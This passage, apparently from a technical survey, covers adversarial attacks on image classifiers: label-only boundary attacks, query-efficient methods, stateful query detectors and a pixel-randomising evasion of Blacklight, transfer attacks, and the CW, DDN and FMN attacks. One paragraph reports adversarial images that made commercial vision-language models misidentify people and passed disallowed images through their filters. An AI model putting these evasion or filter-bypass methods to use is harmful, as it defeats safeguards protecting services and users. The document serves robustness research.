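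Suppose an image has two pixels, the original is at (0, 0), and the model mislabels any image whose first value is 3 or more. (These values ignore the usual range of 0 to 1.) The attack's current image is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the original. A sideways step to (4, 3) keeps the distance at 5 and the label wrong. A step towards the original then brings the image to (3.2, 2.4), at a distance of 4. If the sideways step had gone to (2.6, 4.27) instead, the model would have given the correct label and the attack would have discarded the step. Repeated steps lead towards (3, 0), the closest adversarial example.

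The attack sets its own step sizes. Over a short enough distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. It similarly adjusts the steps towards the original, which usually have to shrink as the image gets closer to it.

### A label-only attack beats the yardstick

The designers tested the Boundary Attack on Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST and CIFAR-10 network designs and on three ImageNet networks. They ran Carlini's released program with its default settings. They scored attacks by the median squared $L_2$ distance divided by the number of pixel values. The table converts this score to ordinary $L_2$ distance so that it can be compared with earlier results. For the ImageNet networks, the conversion assumes the standard input sizes. All of these attacks are untargeted.

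| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.133 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CW | 1.31 | 0.152 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary | 1.68 | 0.131 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The CW attack made the smallest changes on the MNIST network, where those of the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, were 28% larger. On the other four networks, the Boundary Attack and DeepFool both made smaller changes than the CW attack. The gap between the CW and Boundary attacks was largest on ResNet-50, where the Boundary Attack's changes were a third smaller.

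The Boundary Attack needed larger changes than the CW attack in all three targeted tests, by 16% on MNIST (2.26 against 1.94), 5% on CIFAR-10 (0.32 against 0.30) and 32% on VGG-19 (1.22 against 0.93).

The Boundary Attack needed more queries because it had less information about the model. On ResNet-50, it used about 1.2 million queries, or forward passes, per image. The CW attack used about 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier.

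Distilled networks, which hide their gradients, gave little protection against an attack that doesn't use gradients. The median distance rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes the changes as fairly similar in size, although the CIFAR-10 distance rose by about half. The CW attack also needed noticeably larger changes on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Because the two attacks work so differently, the difference between the networks is probably real, if small.

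The designers also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identified brands and one that identified celebrities. The attack used only the name that each model returned. Some images needed changes as small as those needed to fool ImageNet networks, but most needed much larger ones, and some of these had slightly visible noise.

### Were the default settings to blame?

The untargeted results seem to contradict Carlini and Wagner's 2016 tables, where the CW attack beat DeepFool on every dataset. Most of the difference on CIFAR-10 comes from DeepFool, whose distance fell from 0.85 in 2016 to 0.133 in 2017, while the CW attack's fell only from 0.17 to 0.152.

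Carlini and Wagner wrote their own DeepFool program, while the 2017 test used the one in Foolbox, a library of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). The 2016 figures are averages, which a few very large changes can raise, while the 2017 figures are medians. The published numbers aren't enough to tell how much each difference mattered. But weak CW settings can't explain the reversal on CIFAR-10, because the CW result was slightly better in 2017 than in 2016.

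The defaults may still explain why the CW attack narrowly lost. It took 16,000 steps on ResNet-50, less than a tenth of the 200,000 that Carlini and Wagner allowed when they compared losses. The 2017 paper also lists multiple starting points among the attack's features, but the released program doesn't use them. They give a 12% reduction on average, which would have lowered the attack's CIFAR-10 result from 0.152 to 0.134, almost level with the other two attacks. On ResNet-50, the same reduction would have brought it to 0.16, still well behind.

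The CW attack may need different settings for large images than for small ones. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues cut its step size from 0.01 to 0.002 when they moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, some of whom had designed the Boundary Attack, tuned the CW attack by trying 96 combinations of settings. On ResNet-50 its median distance was 0.14, close to the 0.13 of their own new attack, which was the best in the test. This suggests that tuning helps.

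The 2019 test doesn't show how DeepFool compares, because Brendel and colleagues called it much weaker than the CW attack and left it out. DeepFool's 2017 distance of 0.11 on ResNet-50 is below every result in the 2019 test, but the images or the details of the network probably differed, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Their new attack starts from a distant adversarial image and follows the boundary back toward the original, as the Boundary Attack does, but it has full access to the model and uses gradients of the CW margin loss to find the boundary's direction. On an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, it needed a median change of 1.15, while the tuned CW attack needed 3.24. Both attacks had the same access and used the same measure of success, so the difference came from how they searched. Following the boundary may help because gradients tend to be more reliable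 there than near the original image.

Judging a model's robustness by a single attack is therefore risky, even when the attack has full access to the model. Rauber and colleagues had recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change any of them finds for each image.

### Estimating gradients from labels

The Boundary Attack loses most of the information it gathers because it discards every step that fails. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the failed steps. Each one shows a direction that leads back to the correct label, so the attack can estimate which way the boundary faces from a batch of successes and failures.

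HopSkipJump repeats three stages. It begins with a binary search along the line between the current adversarial image and the original, which brings it to the boundary. There it takes many tiny steps in random directions $u_b$ and records $\phi = 1$ if the image is still adversarial and $\phi = -1$ if it isn't. It then averages the directions, reversing the ones that failed:

$$\text{estimated direction} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

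Suppose the boundary is a vertical line with the adversarial region on its right. The attack tries four directions:

| Direction | Still adversarial? | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | yes | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | no | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | yes | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | no | (0.8, 0.6) |

The average is (0.7, 0), which points straight into the adversarial region, so the four yes-or-no answers have revealed the direction of the gradient. The method works only close to the boundary, because anywhere else all four answers would be the same and their average would not indicate the gradient's direction.

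Finally, the attack moves the image in the estimated direction, halving the step if necessary until the result is adversarial. Another binary search then moves the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary. Because the step took the image deeper into the adversarial region, this boundary point is closer to the original than the last one. The first estimate uses 100 random directions, and later ones use more.

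Jianbo Chen and colleagues compared their attack, HopSkipJump, with the Boundary Attack at fixed numbers of queries. Each cell gives the median $L_2$ distance for the Boundary Attack, then for HopSkipJump.

| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 / 2.53 | 5.91 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
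| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

For untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Using fewer queries matters against a real service that limits the rate of requests. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes and 1.2 million would take 11 hours.

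The paper also compares these results with the published CW distances. On CIFAR-10, it says targeted HopSkipJump matches the CW attack's 0.33 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, which fits the table, although the networks were different. On ImageNet, it says HopSkipJump performs about as well as the CW attack after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. That comparison is less fair because it sets an untargeted label-only attack against a targeted CW attack, which averaged 0.96. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted average on ImageNet was 0.32, well below HopSkipJump's 0.84 after 20,000 queries. With a chosen target, HopSkipJump's distance was still 10.95, more than 11 times that of the targeted CW attack. The paper acknowledges that its targeted attack doesn't match full-access attacks on ImageNet within 25,000 queries.

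Hiding gradients did little to stop HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. On a distilled MNIST network, it fooled the model on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. On an adversarially trained network with the same pixel limit, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, while iterative gradient sign, which had full access to the model, succeeded on 7.4%. Jianbo Chen and colleagues suggested that designers of defences use HopSkipJump as an early check. If a label-only attack beats the gradient attacks on a defended model, the defence may be hiding the model's gradients.

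Some of these ideas are older than adversarial examples. *SurFree* (2021) traces them to research on removing watermarks from images, which goes back to 1997. Those attackers also saw only yes-or-no answers, in their case from a watermark detector. They used binary search to reach the detector's decision boundary and estimated gradients there. One of their methods closely resembles HopSkipJump.

### Fewer queries

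Later work has concentrated on getting more from each query, partly by guessing better directions. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues biased the Boundary Attack's random steps towards smooth, low-frequency patterns, selected regions of the image and the gradients of a substitute network. *Polishing Decision-Based Adversarial Noise With a Customized Sampling* (2020) uses earlier failures to steer the random steps away from directions likely to fail again.

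Another approach, called ray search, looks for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. It uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in each direction it tries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up this search and reports better results than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model based on CLIP, a network trained on images and text.

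*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests much smaller budgets. With 1,000 queries to a ResNet-50, both versions of its attack succeeded on 44.5% of images, compared with 26% for SurFree and 9.5% for HopSkipJump. With 100 queries, the better version succeeded on 18%. HopSkipJump reached only 10% with 5,000 queries, yet in its designers' own ImageNet test the median distance fell by three quarters between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The comparison may therefore understate what HopSkipJump can do. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which appeared in May, proposes another method for saving queries.

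### Detecting the queries

All these attacks query the model with thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern. Its detector stores past queries and uses a neural network to measure how similar each new query is to them. If too many past queries are close to the new one, it raises an alarm. It examines a sequence of queries, unlike the detectors in the previous sections, which examine one image at a time. It has to collect some queries before it can start, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains, and it can raise at most one alarm for each group of queries.

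An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over several accounts or making them look less alike. The 2019 paper described a general way to disguise queries, which it called query blinding. A later detector, Blacklight, compares small pieces of each image with a database covering all accounts, so extra accounts don't help. But Lee, Fang and Chang got the Boundary Attack past Blacklight by randomly changing one pixel in every piece (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, 2026).

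Innocent queries can also be similar, such as the nearly identical frames a security camera sends all day. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second test, which tracks the probability of the original label over time. During an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so this probability usually follows a trend. They expected the probability for camera frames to vary without a trend.

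They hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames. The table gives the share of attack queries each detector caught on ImageNet, then the share of innocent queries it flagged.

| Detector | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 83%, 49% | 98%, 37% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 42%, 0% | 50%, 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 98%, 9% | 100%, 4% |

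On average, the new detector identified an attack within 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump needs 100 queries for its first gradient estimate alone, so a service that blocked the attacker on detection would stop the attack before it made any real progress. False alarms are still a problem, because a 4% rate means flagging 4,000 of every 100,000 innocent queries, though a service that receives fewer camera frames might have fewer.

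Lee and colleagues designed their detector for attackers who build an adversarial example by querying the protected model. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the whole CW attack on their own computer and send the service only the finished image, which leaves no sequence of similar queries to detect. The same is true of an attacker who makes the image on a substitute network and relies on it also fooling the protected model.

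## How do transfer attacks compare with it?

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a network they own, the source, and submits it to a network they can't see, the victim. The CW attack can make the example, but at $\kappa = 0$ it stops as soon as the source misclassifies it, and the victim's decision boundary may be in a different place.

### Why the closest example rarely transfers

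Suppose an image can change in two directions, $x$ and $y$. The true class leads by $2 - 4x$ logits on the source and by $2 - 0.5x - 3.5y$ on the victim. The closest adversarial example for the source is at $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$, because changing $y$ would add distance without reducing the true class's lead on the source. At that point, the true class still leads by 1.75 on the victim. If the attacker keeps going along $x$, the victim's label changes only at $x = 4$, eight times as far. The wrong class leads by 14 logits on the source there, so the CW attack would need $\kappa = 14$ to reach that point.

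Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that real networks differ in this way. They compared five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet), and the gradients of any two were almost at right angles for most images. For one image, they mapped the region in which each network gave the correct label. The outer edges of the five regions lined up well, which helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer at all. But VGG-16's region had a small hole that the others lacked. A search for the closest adversarial example could end in that hole and produce an example that fools only VGG-16.

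They then measured transfer on 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. Their main attack used the Adam optimiser, as the CW attack does, but had no distance term, so they used the step size to control how much each image changed. The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness levels, and how often networks other than the source still gave the right label.

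| Change to the image | Size | Still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, small steps | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Optimised, large steps | about 23 | 5–39% |
| One step along the gradient | about 23 | 7–25% |
| Random noise | about 24 | 67–86% |

The CW attack's average untargeted change on Inception v3 was 0.16 levels per value, and even the small changes were about eight times that size. The random noise shows that size alone isn't enough. At the larger size, a single gradient step transferred about as well as 100 steps of optimisation, although it fooled its source model slightly less often.

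### Target labels and ensembles

Making the victim return a chosen label is much harder. Liu and colleagues' targeted examples, with changes of about 23 levels, always fooled the source network, but other networks returned the target label at most 4% of the time. Increasing the changes to about 31 levels raised that maximum only to 5%.

Their maps suggest why untargeted examples transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the correct label, and the edges of that region are similar across networks. A targeted example has to land in the region of one particular label, and those regions differed even between the three ResNets. On the plane they mapped, no network returned more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so most target labels did not appear there.

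Liu and colleagues got around this by attacking several networks at once:

$$\text{minimise } -\log\left(\sum_i \alpha_i F_i(x')_t\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here $F_i(x')_t$ is source model $i$'s probability for the target class, the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, and $d$ is the distance. They gave the sources equal weights and set $\lambda$ to zero.

In the two-direction example, suppose the attacker now owns both networks and wants to fool a third, on which the true class's lead is $2 - 2x - 3y$. The closest example for the first network, at (0.5, 0), leaves a lead of 1 on the third. The closest point that reaches the boundaries of both owned networks is (0.5, 0.5), where the third network's lead is −0.5, so this example transfers. Its distance is only slightly larger, at 0.71 compared with 0.5.

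Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on four of their networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network returned the target label for 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. These changes measured about 30 levels, but their size can't explain the gain, because equally large changes made on a single network had almost never transferred their labels. Untargeted examples made on four networks fooled the fifth on 94% to 100% of images, with smaller changes (about 17 levels) than examples made on a single network.

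When an attack averages probabilities across source networks, a network that has not been fooled barely affects the total. If three sources give the target 99% and the fourth gives it 2%, the average is 75% and the loss is only 0.29. Liu and colleagues' targeted examples fooled individual sources 63% to 99% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet instead added up a separate margin loss for each of MagNet's 32 autoencoders, so each one it had not yet fooled kept its full weight.

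Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, which uses its own set of labels. They judged that 76% of the ensemble images received labels irrelevant to the true content, compared with 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone. They judged the labels close to the chosen target for 18% of the ensemble images and 2% of the VGG-16 images.

### The elastic-net attack

The elastic-net attack, which also got past MagNet, adds an $L_1$ term to the CW objective. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, give this term a weight of $\beta$:

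$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

With $\beta = 0$, this is the CW objective. A positive $\beta$ favours changing fewer pixels. The tanh substitution doesn't work well here. When Chen and colleagues kept it, raising $\beta$ hardly affected the result, so they instead follow each gradient step with a shrinking step. This resets any pixel that has changed by $\beta$ or less and moves the others back towards their original values by $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, changes of 0.35, 0.05 and −0.2 would become 0.25, 0 and −0.1. In their main tests $\beta$ was only 0.001, but the shrinking happens at every step.

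They repeated Carlini and Wagner's transfer test from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one, using random targets. An example counted as transferring only if the distilled network gave it the target label, and the distances are averages over those examples.

| $\kappa$ | CW, success | CW, $L_2$ | Elastic-net, success | Elastic-net, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
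| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 25 | 62.9% | 3.84 | 58.0% | 3.45 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

At equal $\kappa$, the CW attack transfers slightly more often for $\kappa$ between 20 and 30, but the elastic-net examples are closer to the originals at those settings. When the distances are similar, at about 3.9, the elastic-net attack succeeded 76% of the time and the CW attack 63%. This comparison is only approximate because the distances exclude failed transfers.

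The two attacks differed most on the hardest targets, where the best transfer rate at any $\kappa$ was 87% for the elastic-net attack and 30.5% for the CW attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shrinking step, which they say makes the CW attack more robust. They tested transfer on one pair of MNIST networks, and both attacks did best when the changes were large enough for people to notice.

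As a control in the same experiment, Chen and colleagues also ran iterative gradient attacks, searching for the smallest budget that fooled the source model on each image. Fewer than 2% of those examples transferred, about the same as for the CW attack at $\kappa = 0$. The poor transfer therefore comes from stopping at the smallest change, whichever attack is used.

### Momentum and input diversity

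Most later transfer attacks fix a limit on the change to each pixel and increase the source network's error as much as they can within it, instead of looking for the smallest change. Even then, the iterative gradient sign method often transfers worse than the single-step method. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares this to overfitting in training, because the extra steps fit the image to details of one network.

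One remedy, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced, is momentum. The attack keeps a running total of its gradients and takes the sign of the total:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}$$

Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Ordinary sign steps would move the pixel up, down, up and down, returning it to its starting value. With $\mu = 1$ the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time.

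Xie and colleagues' own method is input diversity. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with a black border before computing the gradient. The example then has to fool the source model in many slightly different versions, which makes it less dependent on the exact position of each pixel.

The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception v3, counting any wrong label as a success. The gradient sign attacks could change each pixel value by up to 15 levels. The CW attack used $\kappa = 10$.

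| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Iterative, with diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| Iterative, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |
| CW | 100% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| CW, with diversity | 100% | 16.8% | 11.2% |

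Across all four source networks, the CW attack transferred to other ordinarily trained networks 5% to 16% of the time. Input diversity made it succeed two to four times as often. Xie and colleagues don't report how much the CW attack changed the images, so some of that gain may come from larger changes.

An attack combining momentum with an ensemble of models won the attack track of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference. Xie and colleagues recreated the winning entry and reported that adding input diversity raised its average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%. But three of the six models in that average had also been used to generate the adversarial examples, so their results don't measure transfer. On the other three, which were the competition's best defences, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%.

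### A plain logit loss for targeted transfer

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that simple attacks could do well at targeted transfer without extra models or data. For several years, researchers had thought it required resource-intensive methods, such as training extra models for each target class. Earlier tests had usually stopped after a few steps, before targeted attacks had converged. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), even the iterative gradient sign method, combined with simple transfer methods, reached high targeted success when run for enough steps.

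Zhao and colleagues got a further large improvement from a very simple loss, the target's logit with its sign reversed:

$$f(x') = -Z(x')_t$$

The logit loss is the CW margin loss without the competing class and without the cut-off at $-\kappa$. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 8, 12 and 3 and the target is "dog", the margin loss with $\kappa = 0$ is already at its minimum of zero, while the logit loss is −12 and can keep falling. The logit loss does not limit the change to the image, so the attack must run with a fixed limit on pixel changes.

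Cross-entropy doesn't have a cut-off either, but its slope with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the target's probability. At $p = 0.999$ the slope is −0.001, while the logit loss's slope is always −1. The usual explanation for the logit loss's success is that it avoids this vanishing gradient, but that may not be the whole reason, because sign steps ignore the gradient's size. The gradients also differ in direction, since cross-entropy and the margin loss lower the competing logits as well as raising the target's, whereas the logit loss only raises the target's.

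*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples on a ResNet-50. The target's lead rose quickly in the first few steps with cross-entropy, but it kept growing with the logit loss, and many more examples transferred to VGG-16 with the intended label. This supports Carlini and Wagner's reason for raising $\kappa$. But the logit loss also raised competing logits, so it isn't the most direct way to increase the lead. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that rescaling the logits gives better targeted transfer than the logit loss.

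### Do CW examples transfer?

Whether CW examples transfer depends on $\kappa$ and the dataset. At $\kappa = 0$ they rarely do, as is commonly claimed, and the distilled MNIST network assigned the target label to only 1.1% of them. At high $\kappa$ the claim is wrong for MNIST, where 87% transferred with their target label, though the changes to the images were visible. On ImageNet, the rates were low, at 5% to 16% for $\kappa = 10$, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found only a slight gain from raising $\kappa$.

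The ImageNet comparisons are hard to interpret because the attacks had such different budgets. A change of 15 levels to every input value of Inception v3 has an $L_2$ size of about 30. Carlini and Wagner's average untargeted change on that network, at $\kappa = 0$, was 0.32. Gradient sign attacks don't always use their full budget, and $\kappa = 10$ requires a larger change than $\kappa = 0$, but the gap is still likely to be very large.

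Transfer is much more likely with a larger budget. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports results for a conventional attack made on a ResNet-50 and tried on a DenseNet-121. It succeeded on 5% of images with a limit of 4 levels per pixel, 15% with 8 levels and 43% with 16.

In their main comparison of attacks on commercial services, Mao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0 for the CW attack. They considered this fair because the other attacks have no such setting, though they acknowledged that an attacker might prefer a large $\kappa$. But a $\kappa$ of 0 puts CW at a disadvantage in transfer. A fairer test would raise $\kappa$ for each image until the CW example was as far from the original as the other attack's example, or run the margin loss within the other attack's pixel budget.

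*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the NIPS contest, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source network, the victim network and the data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under the same rules. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 16 levels. It ran for 10 steps if any wrong label counted as success and 300 if it had to produce a chosen label. The study normally used a ResNet-50 to create the adversarial examples and tested them on models including convolutional networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and defended models.

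The benchmark defines an attack as maximising the loss within a fixed distance. The original CW attack instead minimises the distance needed for a given loss, so it would have to be adapted to be included. The natural reference point is iterative gradient sign, which fooled the ResNet-50 source on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. Adding momentum raised the last two figures to 57.9% and 14.5%. GRA, one of the strongest gradient-based methods, reached 84.6% and 46.3% on the same two models. Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods did no better than established baselines under equal conditions.

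Transfer attacks now also work on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked an ensemble of public CLIP models with ordinary PGD. They then submitted the resulting images to systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, aiming to make each respond as if given a different picture. In hundreds of attempts to make a model name the wrong person or to get sexual or otherwise disallowed images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

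Zhang and colleagues didn't use the CW attack, and they credit the ensemble technique to Liu and colleagues' 2016 paper. They deliberately chose a basic method to establish a minimum for what an attacker can do. An attacker who can test several images in private before using one should do better than the reported rates.

According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial images transfer consistently when they are meant to make a model misidentify what is shown, because different models share low-level visual features, but unreliably when they are meant to make it break its rules. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) also used PGD to test LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, but they attacked each model directly, so their results don't measure transfer.

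## Why did it become a standard baseline, and is it still a strong one?

By 2018, researchers who proposed a new attack on image classifiers had to compare it with the CW attack. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, which introduced one such attack, called CW the most effective attack then known for finding small $L_2$ changes when the attacker has full access to the network. Several newer attacks now match or beat CW with a fraction of the computation. How far CW falls behind depends on how long it runs, which network it attacks and which implementation is used.

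### How the attack spread

Carlini and Wagner proposed their attacks as a baseline and suggested that nobody trust a new defence before testing it against them. They released code for the attacks and for training the networks they had attacked, so a designer could reproduce the published results before testing anything new. The attack had also just broken defensive distillation.

Attack libraries made the Carlini and Wagner attack easy to run. Two of the earliest, CleverHans and Foolbox, included it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks from six public libraries and tested versions of the $L_2$ attack from five of them. The 2019 guide to testing defences, which Carlini co-wrote, also pushed designers away from quick attacks like fast gradient sign and towards slower iterative ones.

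The attack's loss is used more widely than the attack itself. According to Cinà and colleagues, most gradient attacks now use cross-entropy, the logit difference from the 2016 paper, or a rescaled version of that difference. Many of them are fixed-budget attacks like PGD, which look for the worst error within a set distance. CW is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run to measure the network's accuracy at each distance, while a single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the accuracy at every distance.

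Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how much the choice of loss affects an attack. They ran PGD with momentum on 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes, changing only the loss. The networks still classified an average of 54.8% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, but only 50.4% when it used the margin loss.

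Cross-entropy sometimes failed for the same reason that older attacks had failed on distilled networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the logits were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient rounded to zero, and PGD was useless until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. The margin loss doesn't have this problem, but its gradient still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They therefore proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$. For an image whose true class is $y$, the attacker maximises

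$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

For a cat with logits of 5, 2 and 1, this is −3/4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same. In the PGD test above, the new loss did no better than the margin loss on average (50.5%), but it fails less badly. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than the new loss and never more than 5% better.

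### Replacing the search for c

The search for $c$ is the slowest part of the CW attack. On MNIST, the best value for an image ranged from about 0.0005 to 32.

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the 2018 rival, doesn't use the constant in the Carlini and Wagner attack. At each step it moves the image slightly along the gradient, then rescales the total change to a set length. That length is reduced by 5% for the next step if the image fools the network, and increased by 5% if it doesn't.

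In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the boundary is at 0.5, DDN starts at a length of 1.05 and reaches 0.512 by its fifteenth step. The next length, 0.486, falls short of the boundary, so the attack goes back up to 0.511. Each further pair of steps reduces the length by about 0.25%.

DDN uses cross-entropy, the loss that Carlini and Wagner had singled out as the worst, but their objections don't apply here. Cross-entropy can't push the image far past the boundary, because DDN grows or shrinks the change based only on the label the model assigns. The loss's uneven gradient also matters less, because DDN takes only the direction from the gradient and sets the size of each step by a schedule.

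The table gives the average $L_2$ distance for untargeted attacks and the time taken to attack 1,000 images on one graphics card. The CW attack ran for nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps each.

| Images | CW | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 in 14 minutes | 1.46 in 1.5 seconds | 1.42 in 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 in 30 minutes | 0.150 in 5 seconds | 0.148 in 48 seconds |
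| ImageNet | 0.469 in 35 hours | 0.383 in 10 minutes | 0.362 in 99 minutes |

DDN is clearly faster than the Carlini and Wagner attack, but it is less certain that it makes smaller changes on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner had reported an average change of 0.32 for their own attack on the same network design, which would beat DDN, although the two tests used different images and the 2016 attack also used several random starting points. DeepFool had the smallest median change of the three on ImageNet (0.27, against 0.32 for DDN and 0.40 for CW), but it failed on 1.5% of the images.

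DDN's advantage over CW is clearest when CW is limited to a short run. With 100 steps and one fixed $c$, CW reached the least likely target on 32% of MNIST images and 66% of ImageNet images. DDN reached it on 100% and 99.5%, respectively, with the same number of steps.

### Following the boundary

DDN works only for $L_2$ changes. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$. Their attack, FMN, goes back to the difference between logits as its loss, and uses it to estimate how far away the boundary is:

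$$\epsilon = \|\delta\| + \frac{\text{lead of the true class}}{\text{size of the gradient}}$$

In the one-dimensional example, the true class leads by 2 and the lead falls by 4 per unit of distance, so the first estimate is 2/4 = 0.5, which is correct. Real boundaries curve, so FMN keeps correcting the estimate until it finds an adversarial example. It then lowers the limit on the size of the change after each success and raises it after each failure, in shrinking steps, so the image zigzags along the boundary towards a closer point. DDN forces every change to the full length of the limit, whereas FMN only shortens changes that exceed it and so can also try smaller ones.

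Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 queries and tuned it separately for every image. The table shows median $L_2$ distances for untargeted attacks.

| Network | CW | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained on $L_\infty$ attacks | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
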